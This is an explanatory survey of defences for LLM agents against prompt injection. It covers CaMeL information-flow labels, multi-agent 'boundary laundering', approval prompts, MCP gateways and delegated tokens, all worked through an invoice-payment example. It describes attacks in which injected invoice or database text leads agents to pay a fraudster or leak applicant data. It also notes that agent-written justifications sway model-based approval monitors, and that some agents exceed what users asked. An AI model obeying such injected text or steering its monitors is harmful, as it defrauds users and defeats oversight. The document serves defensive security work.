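The injected line may well mislead the quarantined model. But that model cannot call a tool, and the program is already written, so the attacker can only change a value. The labels are meant to catch false values.

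Tracking labels in this way is called information-flow control. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for a value z that a program derives from x and y:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as the labels of both x and y. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data together is untrusted. For confidentiality, the permitted readers of z are those who may read both x and y. If finance and purchasing may read an invoice, and finance and legal may read the contract, only finance may read a summary of the two.

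Separating the models is not enough without the labels. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to compare two versions of an e-mail assistant. In the version without labels, an injection can make the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, which the program then sends. The interpreter refuses to send that reply when the data is labeled, however the quarantined model behaves. Information still leaks if the attacker can see the arguments of refused requests, so a refusal should reveal only the name of the tool.

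Labels can also miss the influence of untrusted data when none of its text is copied. Suppose a program marks an invoice "not urgent" and changes this only if the invoice contains a request for quick payment. If there is no request, the value stays "not urgent" and may keep its trusted label, even though it depended on the invoice. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls this implicit propagation. CaMeL's interpreter misses some cases of it, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own system, which extends that interpreter.

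CaMeL's policies check one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a model checker that examines the whole program before any of it runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as "no payment before the supplier lookup", or require that every ticket the agent opens is eventually resolved or escalated. In a test with seven unsafe plans, it rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them, so the comparison shows what the model checker adds but gives little evidence of how often such plans occur.

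### Which values may come from the invoice

Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for payments. Whenever an agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may derive from an untrusted source. This is too strict for invoices. The amount always comes from the invoice, so the rule would block every payment. The company needs a separate rule for each value, for example:

| Value | Source | Possible rule |
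|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Supplier register | Refuse an account from any other source |
| Supplier's name | Invoice | Require exactly one match in the register |
| Amount | Invoice | Require a match with the purchase order and a maximum of €5,000 |
| Payment reference | Invoice | Allow, because it does not affect where the money goes |

Under these rules, text from the invoice cannot fill the account field. Even if the quarantined model returns the fraudster's account number, the number's label shows that it came from the invoice, and the policy blocks the payment. An attacker could still name a different registered supplier, which would send the money to an honest company that isn't owed it, but the purchase order makes this harder.

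The program finds the register entry using a name from the invoice, so under the strict labelling rule the account it finds is untrusted too. The company therefore has to make one deliberate exception and count any account in the register as trusted, whichever name led to it.

The account rule also blocks a legitimate payment when a supplier changes banks and prints its new account number on its next invoice. The program cannot distinguish this invoice from the fraudulent one, so it refuses both. An employee has to telephone the supplier and update the register before the payment can go through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that data with an authenticated origin, such as signed documentation, could be given looser labels. A supplier's signature could justify a looser label on an invoice too, but it would not stop a fraudster who had broken into the supplier's systems.

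### How many legitimate tasks still succeed

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Both systems blocked another 17 for breaking a policy, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. A further 22 failed under both because the program did not do what the user wanted. A better planning model might fix those failures, but it would not necessarily help with the blocked tasks, because some of them may need data flows that the policy forbids.

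Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task completion with more capable models. They used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks in which an orchestrator delegates to four specialised agents, and left out 29 tasks that were impossible to complete as written. Running CaMeL in every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss is therefore shrinking as models improve, but it is still substantial.

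Most of the remaining failures come from writing the program before seeing the data. If an invoice mentions a credit note, an ordinary agent can fetch it. A CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model foresaw the possibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the same constraint to agents that operate a computer screen. The planning model writes the whole program, with its branches and loops, before the agent looks at the screen.

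In another AssetOpsBench failure, some sub-agents that could not find the exact data requested returned data for a similar machine or period, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the substitution. This would be dangerous in a system that handles money. In the invoice system, a search for one supplier might return another with a similar name, so the rule for names in the table requires exactly one match.

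### When a summary passes from one agent to another

CaMeL is designed for one agent. In a team, each agent treats the agent that calls it as its user, so it can end up trusting untrusted text. Suppose the reading sub-agent returns a summary that still contains the injected line. The orchestrator's interpreter labels the summary as untrusted and hides it from the orchestrator's planning model. But the orchestrator's program inserts the summary into its instruction to the paying sub-agent without the label, so that sub-agent's planning model reads the injected line as part of a request from its user.

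Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrate it with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to go to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the applicant database did not change the first two agents' programs, but it passed through the summary into the last agent's plan, and that agent sent the details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

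They also prove that in any team of two or more agents that has a tool returning untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure by itself. The proof assumes that users can ask for one tool's result to be used as input to the next, which most useful systems allow.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message that one agent sends another into an instruction and data. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's planning model. The data goes into named variables that this model cannot read, and the labels stay attached to the variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The orchestrator would therefore send the instruction "pay the supplier named in the variable" and put the supplier's name in the variable.

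To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks per model in each configuration. The table shows the share that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
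| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

In the table, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, so AgentDojo can no longer show whether a defence helps the best models. Its fixed attacks don't adapt as real attackers do. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model. For current models, CaMeL's guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet is a stronger argument for it than the drop from 12.9% to zero.

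That guarantee covers only the choice of actions. The researchers switched off all data policies in these tests. With the same settings, multi-CaMeL could pass the fraudster's account number to the paying sub-agent as a variable, and the sub-agent could pay into that account without any change to its program. So the company would still need the rule that account numbers must come from the register. Multi-CaMeL also assumes that the agents form a tree, with one parent for each sub-agent. Agents that share a memory or message each other freely remain an open problem.

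### Labels that spread too far

If labels only accumulate, almost everything ends up untrusted or secret. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this "label creep" in a simulation without language models. Some tools introduced a high-sensitivity label, and every agent that came into contact with labelled data kept the label from then on. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, since a strict policy might block those calls.

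The arrangement of the agents made a difference. When five agents communicated through a central orchestrator and 4 of the 20 tool calls in a task introduced the label, the affected share was about 5 percentage points higher than with direct links. The orchestrator picked up every label that passed through it and handed it on. But direct links between all agents multiply the connections that somebody has to monitor:

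links = n(n − 1) / 2

Connecting every pair of agents takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread, which supports having one sub-agent read all the invoices.

No arrangement removed the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to lower labels. In *SafeFlow* (2026), labels follow every message between agents, and an action that would otherwise be blocked can proceed only under an explicit rule, which requires that the action is needed for the task and the target is authorised. A model's explanation cannot clear a label. When no rule covers a case, the usual fallback is to ask a person.

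### What the person approving an action sees

Asking a person for approval works only if the person can judge the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

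Frequent prompts make this worse. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is small, but the result fits Anthropic's finding that users approved about 93% of prompts. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that users trust an agent or agree with its actions.

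One remedy is to make each approval cover less. *Options, Not Clicks* limits "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, whereas the comparison system allowed every use of the tool. For example, an employee could permanently allow payments of up to €500 to one supplier's registered account without allowing all payments.

Another approach is to change what the approval prompt shows. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) builds the prompt from the action's effect and ties the approval to that effect. For a payment, the program would fill in the prompt with the values it is about to send to the bank, so the agent could not describe the payment as something else. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also shows the earlier actions linked to the request and their combined consequence, because a payment can look harmless by itself.

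In the GreyZone test described earlier, the confirmation accurately showed who would be paid, but that was the wrong payee. Better prompts would not have been enough, because the user also needed to see that the name came from a note in the invoice and differed from the registered vendor. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels for this purpose, since an attacker cannot manipulate them.

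### Fewer approvals, and approval by machines

Labels can also reduce the number of approval requests, because the program asks for approval only when it cannot establish that an action is safe. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32. FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system that also hides untrusted data from the planning model, needed 19.

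The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, also gives the planning model the policies so it can look for a plan that complies. Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent without labels. These figures measure only interruptions. No people took part, and the researchers assumed that a user would approve every request in a successful task.

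Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an e-mail lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. But vouching for a document covers every line in it, including any injected line the user overlooked, so this option is unsuitable for invoices from strangers.

Some products use a model to approve actions. In Claude Code's Auto Mode, for example, a model decides whether to ask the user, and Anthropic introduced it partly to reduce approval fatigue. This approach is vulnerable because the approving model may read text written by the agent it is supposed to check. Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor received text the agent controlled, so a misled agent could pass misleading text to it. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports that agents' justifications made approving models more willing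 to accept actions that broke the rules. An approval card built from the action's actual effect largely removed this influence, even when the agent's text stayed on the screen.

Much of the invoice approval needs no model. The program can pay automatically when the account comes from the register and the amount matches a purchase order. It can send everything else to the employee, including every request to change a supplier's bank details. Those changes need the most careful review, because once a false account is in the register, every later payment to it will pass the program's checks.

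## The case for checks at the network interface

A company can add rules only to programs it can change, but many of its agents and tool servers come from other firms, and employees install more on their laptops. The company does control its network, so if it sends all agent traffic through a gateway, it can check identity, permission and destination there and record every call, whoever wrote the agent.

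DZone's *Securing and Scaling Goose-to-Java Agent Traffic* describes the problem this solves. Fifty developers run an agent called Goose on their laptops, and every agent connects directly to the same tool servers. The servers don't require a token, so an intern's agent can call every tool that a senior engineer's agent can. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that a database behind an MCP server authorizes requests by the server's identity and cannot identify which agent made them.

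*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* found that more than 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. A company that runs such a server can put a gateway in front of it that requires a token, without changing the server's code.

Alibaba Cloud already runs checks at the network interface on a large scale. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song et al., 2026) describes its production gateway. The gateway maps each identity to the tools it may use and logs in to backend services on the client's behalf, without requiring changes to clients or servers. It also translates between incompatible versions of MCP, which had four releases in 13 months, so companies have a practical reason to install a gateway even if security is not their priority.

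### One tool call through a gateway

Suppose the paying sub-agent asks to pay a supplier €480. The request carries a token, and the gateway checks who issued the token, which server it is for and whether it has expired. The token often identifies the employee who granted access, but it may not show which of her agents is making the request. To record both, the gateway needs a token that names the employee and the agent. *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?* (Posta, 2026) describes how the open-source gateway agentgateway supports such tokens.

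The gateway then checks whether the agent may use the tool. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) presents a proxy that makes this check twice. When an agent asks which tools exist, the proxy lists only those the agent's role permits. It checks again when the agent calls a tool, because the model may have invented the tool's name or copied it from injected text.

Rules in agentgateway can also check a call's arguments, along with the tool's name and the identity in the token, so the company could write "this agent may pay up to €5,000". If a call breaks a rule, the gateway returns an error that the agent can read, so the agent can try something else. Posta recommends wording the error as "unknown tool", because "access denied" would confirm to an attacker that the tool exists.

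If the call passes, the gateway exchanges the token for one that is valid at the payment server and forwards the request. It records the employee, the agent, the tool and the decision. The July 2026 version of MCP also standardizes the names of the fields that carry tracing identifiers. According to *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026), a company can use these identifiers to follow one call from the agent's application through the gateway to the systems behind the server.

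These checks take little time. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) measured a file copy through MCP at about 2.3 milliseconds. A simple access list added at most 0.1 milliseconds, and a more elaborate controller added about 0.3. A gateway on another machine adds a network trip, but a model often takes seconds to produce the call. Some gateways save time by storing the results of token checks, but Körbächer points out that a gateway that stores them for 60 seconds will accept a revoked token for up to that long.

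### Limits on outbound connections

The gateway protects the company only if agents cannot bypass it, so the company's firewall must block every other connection from the machines that run agents. The gateway can then apply a separate list of destinations to each agent. For example, the reading sub-agent may contact the invoice archive, and the paying sub-agent may contact only the payment server.

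Limiting an agent to approved addresses doesn't always keep data safe, as Anthropic learned when Claude uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account on an approved service. A gateway that reads the request can also check whose account it uses. Rules that ignore the destination tend to block too much. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* tested two policies that restrict what an agent may send after it has read sensitive data. Both stopped the forbidden copies, but they also blocked an unrelated note and a legitimate copy to a private location, because neither could make exceptions for acceptable private destinations.

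### Pinning tool descriptions

An agent chooses tools by their descriptions, and whoever runs a tool's server can rewrite its description at any time. *ETDI* (2025) notes that once a user has approved a tool, MCP clients typically do not fetch and check its full definition again. A gateway can make this check for them by pinning, which means storing a fingerprint of each description at approval and withholding the tool if a later description does not match.

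MCP servers change frequently. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the names stayed the same but the description or destination changed. Another figure, 4.2%, is the share that had moved to a different host. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry does not store tool definitions, so a company that wants to pin them must keep its own copies.

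Pinning will mostly raise false alarms. A scan of the code of 14,353 servers found no openly malicious tool descriptions, although it could have missed disguised ones. Someone has to review these alarms, which carries the same risk of fatigue as approval prompts.

A pinned description also does not reveal a change in the code behind it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly tested 59 published tools over eleven weeks, and 7 began to give different responses without a change in version number. ProbeID detects such changes by storing a tool's responses to a set of test inputs when the tool is approved. It later resends a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones.

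The same comparison can pick the genuine tool out of N candidates with identical descriptions. Let γ be the smallest average difference between an impostor's responses and the genuine tool's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly. If the genuine tool is among the candidates and the test inputs are independent, this many inputs are enough:

m > (2/γ²) · ln(2N/δ)

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, ten candidates need 48 inputs and a hundred need 67. An attacker therefore gains little by flooding a registry with copies, although each input must go to every candidate. In a test with an agent, ProbeID reduced corrupted tasks from 15 of 16 to 9. It cannot detect a tool that steals data while giving the usual responses. It also suits lookups better than payments, since testing a payment tool could move real money unless the tool has a test mode.

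### The MCP headers of July 2026

Before July 2026, a gateway had to read the body of an MCP request to find out which tool the agent was calling. The new version of MCP requires clients to copy this information into headers, the short fields that precede the body of a web request. Mcp-Method gives the type of request, such as a tool call, and Mcp-Name gives the tool's name. A server can also designate arguments for clients to copy into headers.

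Körbächer's example is a rule that allows each customer ten calls a minute to a database tool and bans the tool in one region. Ordinary web infrastructure can now enforce such rules, whereas in the cases he had seen, security teams mostly never got them. The gateway still has to decrypt the connection to read the headers, but it can apply the rule without interpreting the body.

The risk is that the header and the body may differ. If the gateway reads one and the server acts on the other, the gateway can approve a harmless tool while the server runs a different one. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warned of this in *The New MCP Specification*, shortly before the release. They work for Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, but MCP's own documents describe the same danger. MCP requires every server that processes the body to reject a request if the two differ. Older versions have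 no such rule, so MCP recommends, but does not require, that a gateway that relies on headers also refuse requests that use an older version.

MCP's maintainers and gateway developers differ on how far to trust the headers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky write that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". Posta, writing for agentgateway, calls a gateway that reads only headers "actively unsafe", because its decisions are only as good as the check in each server. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* suggests a sensible compromise, in which a gateway can safely refuse a call because of its header but should read the body before allowing a sensitive call.

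For payments, the gateway has to read the message body anyway, because the amount and account number are there. Copying them into headers would not remove that need. The Model Context Protocol forbids gateways from relying on copied arguments for security decisions, since a misled model may have chosen them. It also advises against putting personal data in headers, where any proxy along the route could log it.

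### A narrower token at each hand-over

A gateway can enforce only the permissions that a token contains. If the orchestrator gives its own token to every sub-agent, the reading sub-agent arrives at the gateway with permission to pay. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examine this problem on the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model outputs. They consider four threats:

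- **Confused deputy:** an attacker gets an agent to misuse authority it legitimately holds.
- **Token theft:** an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation:** injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions its task does not require.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker takes over a sub-agent whose grant is wider than its task.

From these they derive eight requirements. The table also shows how they rate MCP's July 2026 authorization rules.

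| Requirement | Meaning | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Every permission traces back to a person's grant | Partial |
| Attenuation | A hand-over can only narrow permissions | Absent |
| Bound credentials | A token works only for the agent that received it | Partial |
| Short lifetimes | Tokens expire soon | Provided |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial |
| Revocation | A withdrawal quickly reaches every enforcement point | Partial |
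| Audit trail | Records link each privileged action to its chain of delegation and reveal tampering | Absent |
| Enforcement outside the model | The model never decides what it may do | Partial |

The frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of the eight by default and are vulnerable to all four threats. MCP does slightly better because a token issued for one server does not work on another, which partly protects against theft.

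Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. The result for LangGraph is therefore the best supported, and a separate audit they cite reached a similar conclusion. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the finding shows what developers have to add. The ratings for MCP are less certain, because another table in the same paper lists rotation and revocation as absent and the audit trail as partial. The rating for short lifetimes is also generous, since MCP only recommends short-lived tokens.

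Their remedy is a broker, a gateway that also issues tokens. In the invoice example, it would work like this:

1. The finance employee logs in, and the broker turns her permissions into a token for the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator asks the broker to exchange this token for one that a paying sub-agent can use.
3. The broker issues a token that covers only the sub-agent's task, expires soon and works only with that sub-agent's identity.
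4. The sub-agent sends each tool call through the broker, which checks the token and its limits and records the chain of delegation.
5. If the company revokes the orchestrator's token, every token derived from it stops working too.

OAuth already includes token exchange, and other standards cover identity and attenuation. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and found that none meets all eight requirements alone, so their contribution is combining existing mechanisms.

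In tests, the broker stopped all four threats and eleven attacks on its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so the system depends on reliable proof of identity. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could carry out an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds and each token exchange about 5.4.

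Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The test environment was synthetic, and no live model took part. The figure of 8,100 is the number of actions in that environment, and the two researchers put more weight on the fact that the sub-agent's reach did not grow with the environment. That follows from the design, because the broker allows exactly the actions in the token. The test shows that the code does this correctly, but not how narrow a token can be in a real company before agents fail at their tasks.

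As with attenuation in general, the broker stops a confused deputy from paying the fraudster only if the token names the supplier's registered account.

### The five-plane architecture

Tallam's June 2026 design treats the network as one of five "planes". One plane makes every decision, and the other four carry out those decisions with equipment that most companies already own.

| Plane | What it does | For a payment |
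|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Decides, using the chain of delegation, the plan and the session's history | Allow €480 to the registered account |
| Network | Limits which services an agent may contact, and how often | Open a connection to the payment server only |
| Identity | Issues short-lived credentials | Issue a credential for this payment |
| Endpoint | Checks the machine the agent runs on | Refuse if the machine fails its security check |
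| Data | Limits which records the agent may read | Release this supplier's record only |

Tallam argues that separate decisions by security controls are unsound, because the firewall, the login system and the data filter might each approve a payment on partial information even though the chain of delegation as a whole does not permit it. Besides allowing or denying an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action's arguments, postpone it or undo it.

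If another plane cannot do its part, the action does not go ahead. For low-risk actions, Tallam allows slower planes to finish their checks afterwards, and the action is rolled back if a check fails. A company would not want this for payments, because it may not be able to get the money back.

The design needs cooperation from agent frameworks. Tallam lists seven points where the reasoning plane should be able to intervene, from the formation of a plan to the sealing of the audit record. Every framework offers access at the tool call, but few offer it when the agent forms its plan. A company that can intervene only at the tool call covers one of the seven points. No existing policy language can express everything the reasoning plane needs, and Tallam leaves the design of such a language to others.

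Tallam has tested the audit trail only in a reference implementation, with a simulated agent and simulated planes. Each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so removing a record breaks the chain. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one record, the chain exposed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed those at the end of the chain because no later record remained to show the break. Regularly certifying the latest record exposed all the deletions.

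### Local tools, hidden purposes and a single point of failure

Many tools never use the network. A local MCP server exchanges messages with its client on the same machine, and an agent with a shell can delete files without sending anything. One option is to have the operating system prevent local harm and the gateway check whatever leaves the machine. This works for payments, since the order has to reach the bank.

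*Governed MCP* (2026) instead puts the gateway in the kernel of an operating system called Anima OS, where agents can reach the computer's services only through it. The gateway checks, among other things, whether the agent is trusted enough for the tool, which takes about a microsecond. This closes the gap for local tools, but only on machines that run such a system.

Encryption is another obstacle. A gateway can read traffic on connections that end at the gateway, but not messages that two agents encrypt end to end, as the Agent Network Protocol allows. The company can refuse such messages, but it would lose partners who insist on end-to-end encryption.

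Even when text is readable, its purpose may not be clear. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways with agents based on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Four gateways showed the agent every available tool, and three let it search for the tools it needed. With GPT-5.4, indirect attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time on average with the full list and 30.9% with search, while agents completed about as many legitimate tasks under either design. Almost all of the difference came from attacks through the tools themselves, because an agent that searches reads fewer malicious tool descriptions. When the attack was in data that a tool returned, as with the line in the invoice, the two designs did about equally badly.

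Zheng and colleagues ran the gateways with their default settings, so the result does not show how well strict rules on arguments would work. A gateway can compare the account number in a payment with the supplier register without understanding the invoice. If the company cannot change its payment program, the gateway is a good place for that rule. But somebody has to write the rule and connect the gateway to the register, which is the same work as putting the rule in the program.

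The last objection is that everything depends on one gateway. If the gateway fails, the company must halt its agents or let them run unchecked. Alibaba Cloud therefore runs several copies. Under older versions of MCP, these copies had to share a record of which server was handling each session. The July 2026 version has no protocol-level sessions, so any copy can handle any request.

Extra copies do not help if the rules are wrong, because every copy applies the same ones. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that in one gateway's rule language, a "deny" rule that cannot be evaluated does not block the request. Evaluation could fail when a message is too long for the gateway to read in full. The documentation recommends writing such rules as conditions that a request must meet, so that the gateway blocks the request if it cannot evaluate the rule.

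Extra copies of the gateway also do not help if someone steals the secret a broker uses to sign its tokens, because every copy would accept forged tokens. The bank would then receive payment orders that looked fully authorised. A limit in the payment program would still hold, as long as the program checks the account and the amount itself instead of relying on the gateway's approval.

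## The case for thin protocols, with protection left to deployers

Defenders of thin protocols want a protocol to define how agents and tools exchange messages, and to leave protection to deployers, the people and companies that put agents and servers into use. A payment program that checks every account and amount itself, for example, needs little from the protocol except a request in a known format. Defenders argue that this holds generally.

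One reason to keep a protocol thin is that its designers cannot foresee its uses. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found public MCP servers for recipes, smart homes, property listings, company databases and payments. A recipe server may need no login, while a payment server needs a login, a spending limit and a supplier register, so a single rule for both would either burden the recipe server or leave payments unprotected. The deployer knows which kind of server it is running and can restrict it accordingly. When Willison published a plugin that lets agents query a database, for example, he made it read-only for now. BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes the aim as keeping MCP an "unopinionated, universal standard".

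Mandatory rules also take work, and developers may ignore them. Authorization already takes up most of the time developers spend integrating MCP, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Another MCP feature lets servers mark who a piece of content is meant for, but most developers have not adopted it, and the maintainers may drop it.

A rule that nothing enforces can mislead people. MCP's "roots" feature let a client tell a server which folders it could use. *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) explains that MCP never confined the server to those folders, so developers who used roots for security were relying on a hint. The July 2026 version deprecates the feature.

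Defenders of thin protocols still want protection around the protocol. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Clare Liguori of AWS values MCP as a "control point" where companies can attach policy and authentication. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft adds that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges". MCP's specification likewise leaves enforcement to implementers, in particular the host application.

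### The end-to-end argument

The best-known defence of thin protocols comes from computer networking. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. The network may damage the file, but so may a faulty disk, a bug in the copying software or a memory error. A perfectly reliable network would remove only the first of these risks.

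The program therefore needs its own check. B reads the finished copy back from its disk and computes a checksum, a short number that almost always changes if the file does. B sends the checksum to A, which compares it with the original file's checksum and sends the file again if they differ. This check catches network errors too, so guaranteeing reliability in the network adds nothing to correctness.

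Saltzer, Reed and Clark describe a case at MIT where programmers trusted the network to deliver data intact. The network used checksums on each link between gateways, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes and corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The files' owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

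A partial check in the network can still make the transfer faster. Suppose the network loses one packet in a thousand and the program must resend the whole file if any packet is missing. The chance that a file of n packets arrives complete is:

0.999ⁿ

The chance that every packet arrives is about 37% for 1,000 packets but only 0.005% for 10,000, so the larger transfer would take some 22,000 attempts on average. Resending lost packets inside the network makes the transfer practical, but the program still needs the final check.

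Part of this argument applies easily to agents. Checking a token does not show that an account number is right, just as checking a network link does not detect a disk error. Protocol rules are still useful partial checks, because a server that refuses other servers' tokens has fewer bad requests to examine.

But the argument also depends on the endpoint being able to do the final check. A damaged file cannot change how B computes a checksum, whereas an injected line in an invoice can both supply a false account number and make the model accept it as correct. The model is therefore the wrong endpoint for this check. A file that fails its check also only has to be sent again, but the company may never recover a wrong payment.

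The end-to-end argument works if the company treats its payment program as the endpoint. The 1984 paper warns that designers have to identify the ends carefully. It also accepts some control at a lower level, because automatic encryption in the network can keep a misbehaving program from exposing data. Sandboxes and gateways have a similar purpose. The argument therefore supports leaving the account check out of MCP, but not leaving it to the agent.

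### Why MCP removed sessions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became thinner in July 2026, when it dropped sessions. Under the previous version, a client sent a request to open a session, and the server returned an identifier that the client attached to every later request. A company running several copies of its payment server had to route each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared store of session data. The project's *2026 MCP roadmap* lists sessions among the problems that appeared when companies ran remote servers at scale, and developers had often asked for a version without them.

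Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of the server can answer it. Willison estimates he had tried to build the database plugin about three times before, and he finished it the week of the release, along with two other MCP projects.

The change also improved security. MCP no longer has session identifiers, which an attacker could steal to impersonate a logged-in user. Servers may now question the user only while handling a request from the client, a restriction that earlier versions only recommended. The server returns its question, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, already ran its MCP server without sessions and could not easily ask such questions before. Its tools can now ask the user to confirm a query that would delete data.

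### State that the client now carries

Some work still needs memory between requests. Suppose the payment server lets an agent assemble a batch of payments before submitting them. The server can create the batch and return a handle, a short string that identifies it. The model then includes the handle each time it adds a payment. Model Context Protocol's May 2026 account of the release candidate argues that handles often work better than hidden session data because the model can pass them between tools. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that a visible handle makes the state easier to audit.

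Critics object to this same visibility. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker who can read or insert text in the conversation may be able to misuse a handle. The attack works only if the server accepts the handle without checking who sent it. Park summarises MCP's guidance as checking the handle against the caller's authorization on every call and setting rules for when it expires. The authorization check keeps outsiders away from the batch, but it does not stop a reading sub-agent that shares the paying sub-agent's token.

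Confirmations need protection too. When the payment server asks the employee to confirm a €480 payment, it can send the client a block of data describing the payment, which the client returns with the answer. The server must detect any change to the block, or it may make a different payment from the one the employee confirmed. Zavodchik and colleagues note that MCP includes a warning to developers to verify this data but does not prescribe a method.

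One common method is for the server to sign the block with a secret key. The signature would let the server detect a change to the block, but not reuse of the same confirmation. To avoid paying twice, the payment system still needs a record that all its copies share, even though MCP no longer requires shared storage for sessions.

| Subject | Duty under the July 2026 version | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
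| Handles | Check on every call that the caller may use the handle | Server developer |
| Data returned with a confirmation | Detect changes and repeated use | Server developer |
| Details a client sends about itself | Never treat them as proof of identity or permission | Server developer |
| Long-running tasks | Tie each task to a user and limit the resources it uses | Server developer |
| Stored lists of tools | Mark which lists users may share, and keep the others separate | Server and client developers |
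| Interactive pages that a server supplies | Remove harmful code and display the pages in a sandbox | Server and host developers |

Zavodchik and colleagues conclude that developers increasingly have to make security decisions that the protocol used to enforce, though this somewhat overstates what the old protocol did, since servers also had to protect their session identifiers. The greater loss is probably shared code, because an SDK could manage session identifiers the same way for every server, whereas each developer now designs handles separately and can forget a check.

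### The dispute over local servers

An MCP client starts a local server by running an operating system command stored in the client's settings. ARMO, a security company, explains that the official SDKs run this command without checking that it starts an MCP server. An outsider who can influence the settings may therefore be able to run a program of their choice on the computer.

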